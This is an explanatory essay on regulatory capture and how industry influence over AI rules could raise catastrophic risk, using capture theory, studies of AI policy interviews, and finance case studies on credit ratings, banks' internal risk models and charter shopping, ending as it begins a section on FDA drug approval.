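# How Captured AI Regulation Could Make Catastrophes More Likely

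## What regulatory capture is and how it could raise the risk of catastrophe

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railroads, trucking and airlines, and commentators on the left and the right have since blamed capture for the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Critics also alleged capture when governments began to write rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these systems, have much of the technical knowledge that regulators need and a large financial stake in what regulators decide.

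Capture usually harms the public through higher prices or poorer service. It is harder to tell whether it could also make a catastrophe more likely, meaning an accident or act of misuse that kills people on a very large scale. A weak rule can leave people in more danger than no rule at all, even though companies remain free to be more careful than it requires, because it also affects which companies stay in the market and how much people trust their products.

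### Two conditions

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that runs against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. An agency that writes a bad rule through its own confusion has not been captured, and neither has a legislature that a company persuades to pass a good one. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, particularly in AI, where officials often lack the expertise to judge systems without the developers' help. A list of meetings between lobbyists and officials is therefore not enough to establish capture, because it doesn't show that the resulting policy harmed the public.

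The public interest is hard to define. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 distinct goals, from privacy to economic competitiveness. Only preventing harm had wide support, coming up in 15 of 17 interviews. This makes catastrophe a somewhat easier case than most, because people who disagree about innovation or fairness can still agree that a higher chance of mass death counts against a rule. But they may well disagree about how much of that risk to accept in return for AI's benefits.

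### Stigler and the control of entry

The best-known version of capture theory comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on it.

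The core of the theory is Stigler's explanation of why an industry with political power usually asks for limits on new competitors instead of cash. A subsidy attracts new firms, which share it until little remains for the firms that lobbied. Control over entry lets those firms keep the benefit. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though firms filed more than 5,000 applications for new certificates a year. Later writers call it entry-barrier capture when incumbents, the companies already established in a market, obtain rules that keep competitors out.

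Stigler also looked for signs that railroads had influenced the weight limits states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits.

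Voters put up with such rules because each loses little and has no reason to study them, while a small group of producers has a lot at stake and can organize. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on economics and politics, traces this part of Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms, because they can bear the cost of compliance far more easily than small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point in his later reading of Stigler, which the blog Conversable Economist summarized in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the argument to AI using the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named for two groups that favored bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers for profit. The institute casts AI safety advocates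 as the Baptists, which would make established developers who want fewer rivals the bootleggers.

### Weakened rules and the burden of proof

Stigler's most famous sentence is overstated. Fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, a reassessment in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss have made two more specific criticisms.

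Industries often want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it corrosive capture when industry gets rules or enforcement weakened. An entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, whereas lighter rules save nearly all of them money, so companies unite more easily behind lighter rules. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

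Carpenter and Moss also object to the evidence used to show capture. Stigler held that scholars should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They give the example of American workplace limits on cotton dust. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia, public support for the rule, or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain their silence.

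Carpenter and Moss set a much higher standard for diagnosing capture. They say the accuser should state a model of the public interest that evidence could refute, and show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest to meeting this standard among American cases, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that the standard will miss some real cases. It probably misses many in AI, where most of the relevant conversations are private.

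### Capture without bribes

Regulators can also come to share an industry's assumptions without being bribed. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three ways it happens: regulators tend to favor the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

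Kwak cites experiments in which these effects appear without a material reason. Trainee Swiss army officers who had been randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. In another experiment, researchers gave some players "star" status, supposedly based on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and those players received better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak's evidence from regulators themselves is thinner and more anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that supervised the bank.

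When skeptics asked Kwak how he could prove that cultural capture changes regulators' decisions, he conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that he could not, because those decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate this one. He had also warned that a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, since a sensible gamble can lose. That warning matters a great deal for catastrophes, because they are so rare that an observer can learn little from one disaster, or from twenty quiet years, about whether a rule changed the odds.

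### What AI policy experts feared

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), three features make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources in few hands. AI has all three. The most direct evidence on how companies use these advantages comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly with people in US government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus four in the European Union and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

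| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem and steering attention toward some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing resources and posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts from officials or releasing them selectively | 9 |
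| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas AI companies are usually accused of wanting heavy regulation to shut out rivals. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet commercialized their products, though they have since done so. The other said such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

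Most interviewees also did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it has while the rules are still under debate. Their sample was small and not random, and almost no binding rules existed yet for companies to influence. The table counts the interviews in which a channel was described as important, and those counts don't show that the channel changed a law.

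A larger and newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. The researchers sorted the tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the situation an emergency but state that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. One of their two most frequent categories covers companies that break existing laws or interpret them in contentious ways. This may be serious misconduct, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it is capture only if the companies have also swayed the law or its enforcement in their favor.

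### Three pathways to catastrophe

If an industry captures the rules for a dangerous technology, the danger could grow in three ways. Even the most extreme version of the worry, that AI safety rules could raise the risk of human extinction, depends on mechanisms like these.

**Entrenching unsafe companies.** A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them further spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. This is a good outcome if current practice is safe, but if it is unsafe, the law protects it, because the company can answer every demand for more caution by pointing to its compliance. The protection is stronger where a weak federal law displaces stricter state laws, an effect called preemption, which Wei and colleagues list among the possible results of capture. An exemption for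 one company, or a regulator who never enforces the rules, can protect unsafe practice in a similar way. However, the unsafe company would often have survived without the rule, so harm follows only if something else, such as a stricter state law, lawsuits or the loss of customers, would have reformed it or driven it out.

**Blocking competition that would improve safety.** The airlines and truckers Stigler described kept out rivals that might have charged less. A rival might also have been safer, and a rule written around the incumbent's technology can shut out better designs along with worse ones. This pathway looks the most doubtful for frontier AI, because the cost of training already excludes most entrants, both imitators and serious challengers. Competition can also increase the risk if companies skip tests to release first. Entry barriers raise the risk only where buyers can recognize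 and reward a safer product.

**False assurance** is an official or certified finding of safety that the evidence does not support and that leads others to drop their own precautions. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney saw commercial value in something similar when he advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission, he wrote, "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and it would also protect the companies from harsher legislation. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records one man's prediction and does not show how the Commission behaved. With AI, a hospital or power company that trusts an official certificate might skip its own tests and give a system more control. False assurance has this effect only if people believe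 the certificate.

### When a captured rule is worse than none

Each pathway has to be tested for whether the captured rule does harm or only helps less than it should. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence has reduced a regulation's benefits but the public still gains from having it. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement. Telling these apart requires a baseline, which is an estimate of the risk without the rule. A captured rule has made things worse if it raises risk above the baseline, but has only failed to help enough if risk stays at the baseline or falls a little below it. People who object to capture often prove that a rule failed to help, then write as though they had proved that it did harm. That is a much stronger claim and, if true, a reason to repeal the rule and not just repair it.

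Weak rules can do harm even when nobody is fooled by them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a developer who builds a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and both share revenue that rises with its safety. A simple case shows how a rule on the specialist alone can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5 and the product reaches a safety level of 1. Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.8. If the developer still adds 0.5, it earns 0.75. If it adds nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.8 and still makes a small profit, and the developer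 earns 0.8. So the developer stops paying for safety, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8. A minimum above 1 would raise safety, provided both companies stayed in the business.

Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split and find the backfiring across a wide range of settings. They also find that suitable minimums for both companies can make safety higher than it would be with no rule. Their model doesn't include lobbying, but someone Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would seek the arrangement that backfires in it, where the requirements apply to companies that deploy AI models but not to the models' developers.

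False assurance can raise the total risk from a dangerous technology by increasing its use. As a hypothetical example, suppose that with no rule, companies make 10 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A captured rule then lowers the chance slightly, to 0.9% per release, and adds an official seal of approval. Because customers and investors trust the seal, releases double to 20. The chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 16.5%, even though each release is safer than before.

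| Case | Releases | Chance of disaster per release | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| Captured rule, no extra releases | 10 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Captured rule, seal doubles releases | 20 | 0.9% | 16.5% |
| Stronger rule, seal doubles releases | 20 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| No rule, releases double anyway | 20 | 1% | 18.2% |

The result depends on how much the seal increases the number of releases. At a 0.9% chance of disaster per release, the captured rule is safer than no rule if the seal brings releases to 11, but more dangerous if it brings them to 12 or more. If releases double, the rule has to cut the chance per release roughly in half, to about 0.5%, to break even. The result also assumes that releases fail independently. If they all shared one hidden flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, extra releases would not add to the chance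 of a disaster, and the captured rule would be slightly safer than no rule.

Entry-barrier capture can instead lower the total risk. Incumbents who shut out their rivals might grow careless, with a 1.5% chance of disaster per release, but make only 5 releases between them. The total chance of disaster would then be about 7.3%, below the 9.6% with no rule, even though the rule served the incumbents and made each release more dangerous.

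The last row of the table is the easiest one to overlook when alleging false assurance. If demand would have doubled the releases even without a seal of approval, the proper baseline is 18.2%, and the captured rule has lowered the risk to 16.5%. To show that the seal did harm, a critic needs evidence that it caused the extra releases or led people to drop precautions they would otherwise have kept.

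## Finance: credit ratings, banks' own risk models and the choice of supervisor

Finance is a good place to look for evidence that official approval led people to drop their precautions, because the approvals, the sales and the later failures all left detailed records. Before the crisis of 2007–2009, US regulators relied on private agencies' ratings to judge which bonds were safe, although the bonds' sellers paid for those ratings. Regulators in many countries let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and American banks could change supervisors by changing their legal form. Each arrangement gave companies some control over an official judgment about themselves. These arrangements count as capture only if industry influence produced them, which is harder to show.

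### How private ratings became official

A credit rating is an opinion, usually given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay. The business began in 1909, when John Moody published a guide to railroad securities. At first, Moody's company and its rivals sold printed information to investors. The think tank Demos traces the official role of ratings to the crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed. Regulators realized they could not evaluate the bonds of tens of thousands of companies and public agencies themselves, so they gradually wrote ratings into their rules.

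In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote credit ratings into its capital rules for brokers. The rules required brokers to hold capital to absorb losses on the securities they owned, but allowed them to hold less against highly rated bonds. The SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", so that brokers couldn't rely on ratings from just anyone. It later used the term in its rules on money market funds, and other regulators used it in their rules on insurers and banks. Ratings then determined what many institutions could buy and how much capital they needed.

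The SEC did not explain how a firm could earn this recognition, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that it never defined the term before Congress passed a law on rating agencies in 2006. The subcommittee thought this helped entrench Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which issued about 98% of ratings. A newcomer needed a national reputation to gain recognition, but had trouble building one while its ratings did not count for regulatory purposes. This was the kind of entry barrier Stigler described, though a regulator can create one by being vague, even if no firm lobbies for it.

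According to the Senate report, investors originally paid for ratings by subscription, but since 1970 the agencies have charged the issuer, meaning the company or bank that sells the bond. An issuer wants the highest grade it can get and can take its business to another agency. In theory, concern for their reputations would keep the agencies honest, because an agency whose top-rated bonds kept defaulting would lose investors' trust and then its clients. The agencies' official role weakened that discipline, because an investor who needed a top grade to satisfy a rule needed it whether or not the grade was believable.

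### How mortgage securities earned top grades

Banks turned risky home loans into safe-looking bonds by pooling thousands of them and selling claims on the borrowers' payments, known as mortgage-backed securities. They divided these securities into slices, called tranches, that absorbed losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of loans and the top tranche has first claim on $80 million. Its holders lose nothing until losses pass $20 million. If selling the house recovers half of each defaulted loan, more than 40% of the loans must default before the top tranche loses money. A rating agency could therefore give AAA, the highest grade, to most of the securities backed by a pool of risky loans if it believed that so many loans would never default together.

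The lower tranches were harder to sell. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, banks found buyers for them by creating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pooled lower tranches from many mortgage pools and divided the new pool in the same way. The agencies rated much of the result AAA, reasoning that tranches backed by houses in different places would not all fail at once.

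Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the commission's staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The commission's chairman said at a hearing in June 2010 that Moody's had given AAA grades to 42,625 mortgage-backed securities in those years (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). It gave 9,029 of those grades in 2006 alone, or more than 30 every working day. Only four American corporations had a AAA grade from Moody's at the time of the hearing.

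Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, or about $720 billion. Investors lost far less than that, because a downgrade is a change of opinion and not a loss. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008 across all structured finance, the wider market for securities built from pools of loans. Nearly a third had been rated AAA.

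Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a rating agency followed its own model or overrode it. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, could tell for one leading agency because they had both its main model's output and the ratings it issued. They studied 916 CDOs sold from 1997 to 2007. The agency frequently departed from its model in the issuer's favor by allowing a larger AAA tranche, and these adjustments grew over time. In a working-paper version, the average AAA tranche was 12.1% larger than the model implied.

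Griffin and Tang found that the likely ordinary reasons for the adjustments explained little. The CDOs that did worst in the model, with the smallest AAA tranches, received the largest adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The model's own output would have been more accurate than the published ratings, so the agency's adjustments made the ratings worse. This is the strongest evidence in the ratings case that bad models were not the only problem.

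### The correlation mistake

The models themselves also had a serious flaw, as a small example shows. Suppose a security fails only if five loans all default, and each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the security's chance of failing is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the loans always default together, it is 1 in 20. Each loan's risk is the same in both cases, so an analyst who assessed every loan correctly could still be wrong about the security's risk by a factor of 160,000.

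Real mortgages fall between the extremes, and even a small chance of a shared shock matters a lot. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance of a housing slump in which each loan has an 80% chance of defaulting. In normal times each loan is a little safer than before, so its overall chance of default stays at 5%. The security now has about a 1-in-150 chance of failing, nearly always because of the slump. The table also shows a much rarer slump of the same severity.

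| How the defaults are related | Average chance that one loan defaults | Chance that all five default |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of a slump | 5% | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 1-in-50 chance of a slump | 5% | About 1 in 150 |
| All default together | 5% | 1 in 20 |

An analyst with thirty years of good data might easily have seen no slump, and would then have had little basis for choosing between the first two rows.

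The same arithmetic applies to the people who check for risk. If three assessors each miss 5% of unsafe products and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one unsafe product in 8,000. If they use the same method on the same data, they will miss the same products, which is one in 20. Extra assessors add safety only as far as their errors differ. A government that licensed five companies to test AI models would gain little over licensing one if all five ran the same tests and a dangerous model could pass them.

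Benmelech and Dlugosz found that more than 80% of structured finance tranches had ratings from two or three agencies. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of how the agencies responded to competition, found that investors paid extra for CDOs that both Moody's and S&P had rated. Yet AAA tranches with both ratings defaulted more often than those with only one. The agencies had disagreed considerably about how closely defaults would move together, and sometimes about the quality of the underlying assets, but they typically approved AAA tranches of exactly the same size. Their models had some independence, but the ratings investors saw did not reflect it.

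### More competition among raters

One explanation in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* is that an agency raised its ratings above its model's output when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as competition from Fitch increased, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, became a worse guide to default and matched less closely the interest rates that investors demanded. The paper compared corporate ratings where Fitch had a larger or smaller share of the market. Fitch's growth into a serious third agency offered a chance to test the effects of competition, which the authorities had long seen as a cure for the dominance of Moody's and S&P.

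Competition improves a product when the buyer wants quality. Issuers bought the ratings and wanted high grades, so an additional agency gave them another place to seek one. This market fits the earlier claim that entry barriers raise risk only where buyers reward safety, since a barrier that kept out a third rater might have made ratings more accurate.

The finding is contested, because Fitch could have grown most in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for this problem and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of corporate bond ratings. But competition may have had its worst effects on the ratings of CDOs, where the pressure on agencies was probably strongest. A handful of investment banks brought the agencies most of their CDO business, whereas thousands of companies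 issue corporate bonds, so losing one of them hardly matters to an agency. The evidence that agencies matched each other's leniency comes from CDOs.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators have gone further and let banks assess their own risks. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders would lose before depositors and other lenders did, and regulators set a minimum. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, an ordinary loan to a company required the same capital however safe the company was. This encouraged banks to make riskier loans, which paid more interest and needed no more capital. The next agreement, Basel II, let a bank with an approved model estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement.

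The formula accounted for correlation by assuming that a common economic shock affects all borrowers, and it required enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand. But the bank still supplied the default estimate, and a lower estimate saved it money by reducing the capital it had to hold. Under the formula's standard assumptions, an ordinary €100 million corporate loan with an estimated 2% annual chance of default requires about €9.2 million of capital. Lowering the estimate to 1% cuts the requirement by a fifth, to about €7.4 million.

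Germany introduced the new rules in 2007. Banks could adopt the model-based approach or keep a more traditional one, and those that adopted it moved their loans over in stages, so the same bank had loans under both approaches at once. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan-level data from the central bank to compare these loans, and even loans to the same borrower, over the same period. The comparison matters because a recession began soon after the reform. Defaults would have exceeded many banks' forecasts in any case, but the recession affected loans under both approaches.

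Banks systematically underreported risk to regulators. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate, which is about the size of the difference in the example above. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often even though the rules treated them as safer. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk missing from their estimates.

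An honest mistake would not produce that pattern or explain why, in the 2021 version, banks that stood to gain more from underreporting did more of it. Large banks gained from the reform at the expense of smaller ones, because a model is expensive to build and get approved, and large banks could spread that cost over many loans. A claim of harm requires a baseline, and compared with the cruder rule it replaced, the new rule seems to have left banks less able to absorb losses.

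Still, the study shows how banks exploited the rule once it existed and does not examine how they influenced its design. Supervisors had to approve the models, and they may have missed the problem because they lacked information the banks had. The closest parallel in AI is a law that bases a developer's obligations on the developer's own estimate of how dangerous its model is. The German data suggest that a regulator should compare such estimates with later events, and with the estimates the developer uses when its own money is at stake.

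### Choosing a supervisor

American banks could also look for a more agreeable regulator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised banks with national charters, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, or thrifts, with federal charters. A bank could switch regulators by applying to convert its charter. In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender, announced that it would do so, in a move covering $88.9 billion of assets. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) noted that some people thought the new regulatory structure was more tolerant.

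Countrywide's stated reason was that it wanted one regulator instead of two. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent company, and the Comptroller supervised the bank. National banks also faced stricter capital guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). The OTS approved the conversion on March 5, 2007. *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), a syndicated Washington Post story, reported that Countrywide had felt pressure from its existing supervisors and that the OTS had promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending.

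The OTS had a financial reason to attract companies, since it depended on fees from those it regulated and competed with other agencies for the largest of them. In the agency's *2007 Annual Report*, its director, John Reich, described promoting the advantages of the thrift charter and mentioned a new OTS information booth for banking conferences. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, argued that both the OTS and the Comptroller had come to see banks as customers. It said they hesitated to act against a bank that could respond by changing its charter and taking its fees with it.

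In 2008 the government seized three of the OTS's largest institutions, IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey Savings (UPI 2008). This doesn't prove that the agency's leniency ruined them, because thrifts specialize in home loans and a crash in house prices would have hurt them under any supervisor. Countrywide is even weaker evidence of harm. By March 2007 it had already made most of the loans that later went bad, and the rating agencies began their mass downgrades only four months later. It would almost certainly have been in trouble anyway, but its case shows that a very large lender could choose its supervisor and that the supervisor wanted the business.

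Under US law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose who comes next. This is close to the ideal test of what leniency does, which would send a strict supervisor and a lenient one to the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare the soundness grades that federal and state examiners gave the same banks under the same rules.

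Federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising grades more often. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios, so the stricter examinations seem to have changed what banks disclosed or did. In the version published in 2014, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks in more lenient states failed more often and repaid less of the government assistance they had received.

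The rotation gives good evidence that supervisors differ. The link with failures is less certain, because states also differ in their economies and in the banks they attract. Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation for the differences between states. In the 2012 working paper, they wrote that capture by industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of them. By 2014, they had found no support for the idea that regulators were lenient out of self-interest, including the hope of a job in the industry. They pointed instead to the weight state regulators gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to a shortage of resources.

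A state official who goes easy on a bank because local businesses need loans may be serving the public as the official understands it, or may have absorbed the bank's view of what the state needs. The second case would be what Kwak calls cultural capture, but both would look much the same in the data. For anyone designing a regulator, the distinction may matter less than the fact that two agencies applied identical rules and one was consistently more lenient. Companies that can choose between them are likely to prefer the more lenient one. Rotation between agencies removes that choice, as would assigning auditors at random, which reformers have proposed for other industries.

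### How much was capture?

The rating agencies say they made the same mistake as everyone else. When the Senate report came out, S&P said that it, "like many others", had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. It also said that its downgrades reflected the decline in the loans and did not cause it. The agencies' explanation has considerable merit. Benmelech and Dlugosz considered models that missed economy-wide correlation a main cause of the collapse in ratings. They found some signs that issuers shopped for the most generous agency, but since most tranches had more than one rating, shopping cannot account for most of the failure.

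The boom also had causes that had nothing to do with rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, and that low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages had fed the bubble. It also described foreign investors looking for debt almost as safe as US government bonds but with a slightly higher return. These investors would have wanted AAA securities even if no American rule had mentioned ratings.

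But error does not explain the adjustments that Griffin and Tang documented, which moved ratings away from a more accurate model and toward what issuers wanted. Senate investigators published internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A trade-press summary, *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*, reports that some staff knew the ratings would not hold and that the agencies delayed stricter criteria. The agencies probably made an honest mistake about correlation and then were slow to correct it because it was profitable.

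A rating agency that inflates grades to please a client has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't show that it has captured its regulator. Evidence of capture has to come from the policies that gave the ratings regulatory force. Regulators seem to have adopted the early policies because they needed a judgment that they couldn't make themselves. A stronger candidate for capture is the law that barred the SEC from overseeing the agencies' rating models, which the Senate subcommittee listed among its findings. The law served the agencies' interest and weakened the public's protection. But Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the agencies sought the bar and that their efforts brought it about.

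The OTS comes closer to meeting the standard, because the regulator itself behaved as the theory predicts. It recruited its largest institutions and depended on them for money, and the Senate investigators concluded that its officials neglected oversight of Washington Mutual to protect what they called their "constituent". It is hard to say, though, how many of the losses a stricter supervisor would have prevented.

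Ratings are therefore a much better example of false assurance than of capture. The official role of ratings also did some harm. The Senate subcommittee found that rules requiring investment-grade or AAA assets created pressure for inflated ratings, and that the downgrades triggered sales of securities that had lost their investment-grade status. The institutions that sold had bought the securities partly because of their grade. Investors not bound by such rules also relied on the grades. Without the official role, there would probably still have been a mortgage boom with inflated grades, though perhaps a smaller one. None of these studies measures the difference.

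### What changed after the crisis

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that a bank's capital requirement would no longer depend on private ratings. The Act also set up an office in the SEC to inspect the rating agencies every year, and it abolished the OTS and moved most of its work to the Comptroller. It did little about the central conflict of interest in the ratings business, as Insurance Journal observed at the time, and issuers still pay for most ratings. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings, which would have given investors a reason to prefer the more accurate ones. The Comptroller still gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, as the OTS did.

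After the ratings were removed, somebody still had to judge risk, and the largest American banks do part of that work with their own models. They calculate their capital requirements twice, once by a standardized method and once with their internal models, and must meet the stricter result, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. A model that understates risk cannot lower a bank's requirement below the standardized figure. The largest banks also have government examiners working permanently on their premises, an arrangement that AI companies have begun to imitate.

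US regulators now plan to drop the double calculation. In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed a single standardized method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would end the use of internal models for credit risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would keep models for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in the prices of traded assets, with a standardized method as a fallback. Capital for a corporate loan would depend partly on the borrower's "assessed creditworthiness", which banks would generally still have to judge for themselves because Dodd-Frank took ratings out of the rules.

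The plan relies less on banks' models, and its proposals would together reduce the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals for public comment by six votes to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports. A lower requirement isn't enough to prove corrosive capture, because a regulator can reasonably decide that overlapping rules required too much capital.

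Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). Until new rules take effect, the largest banks must still calculate their capital both ways and meet the stricter result.

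## Drugs: approval deadlines, company fees and the OxyContin label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new prescription drug before it goes on sale, so American drug companies cannot choose a lenient regulator the way banks and bond issuers could. The FDA's own scientists judge the evidence, but drug companies now pay for most of that work and negotiate its deadlines. Critics say the deadlines have made approvals less safe, and the 1995 label of the painkiller OxyContin is a notorious case of false assurance. Other critics say the FDA harms patients by being too strict.

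### How the FDA approves a drug

A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, usually in three phases of increasing size, and sends the results to the FDA in an application. Before the agency decides, its staff write separate assessments of the medical evidence, chemistry, statistics, pharmacology and labeling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems the company must fix.

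When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, a long document that tells doctors what the drug is for, how to use it and what can go wrong. The company proposes the text, and the FDA makes the final decision. A company may promote its drug only in ways consistent with the label, so one favorable sentence can be worth a lot of money.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

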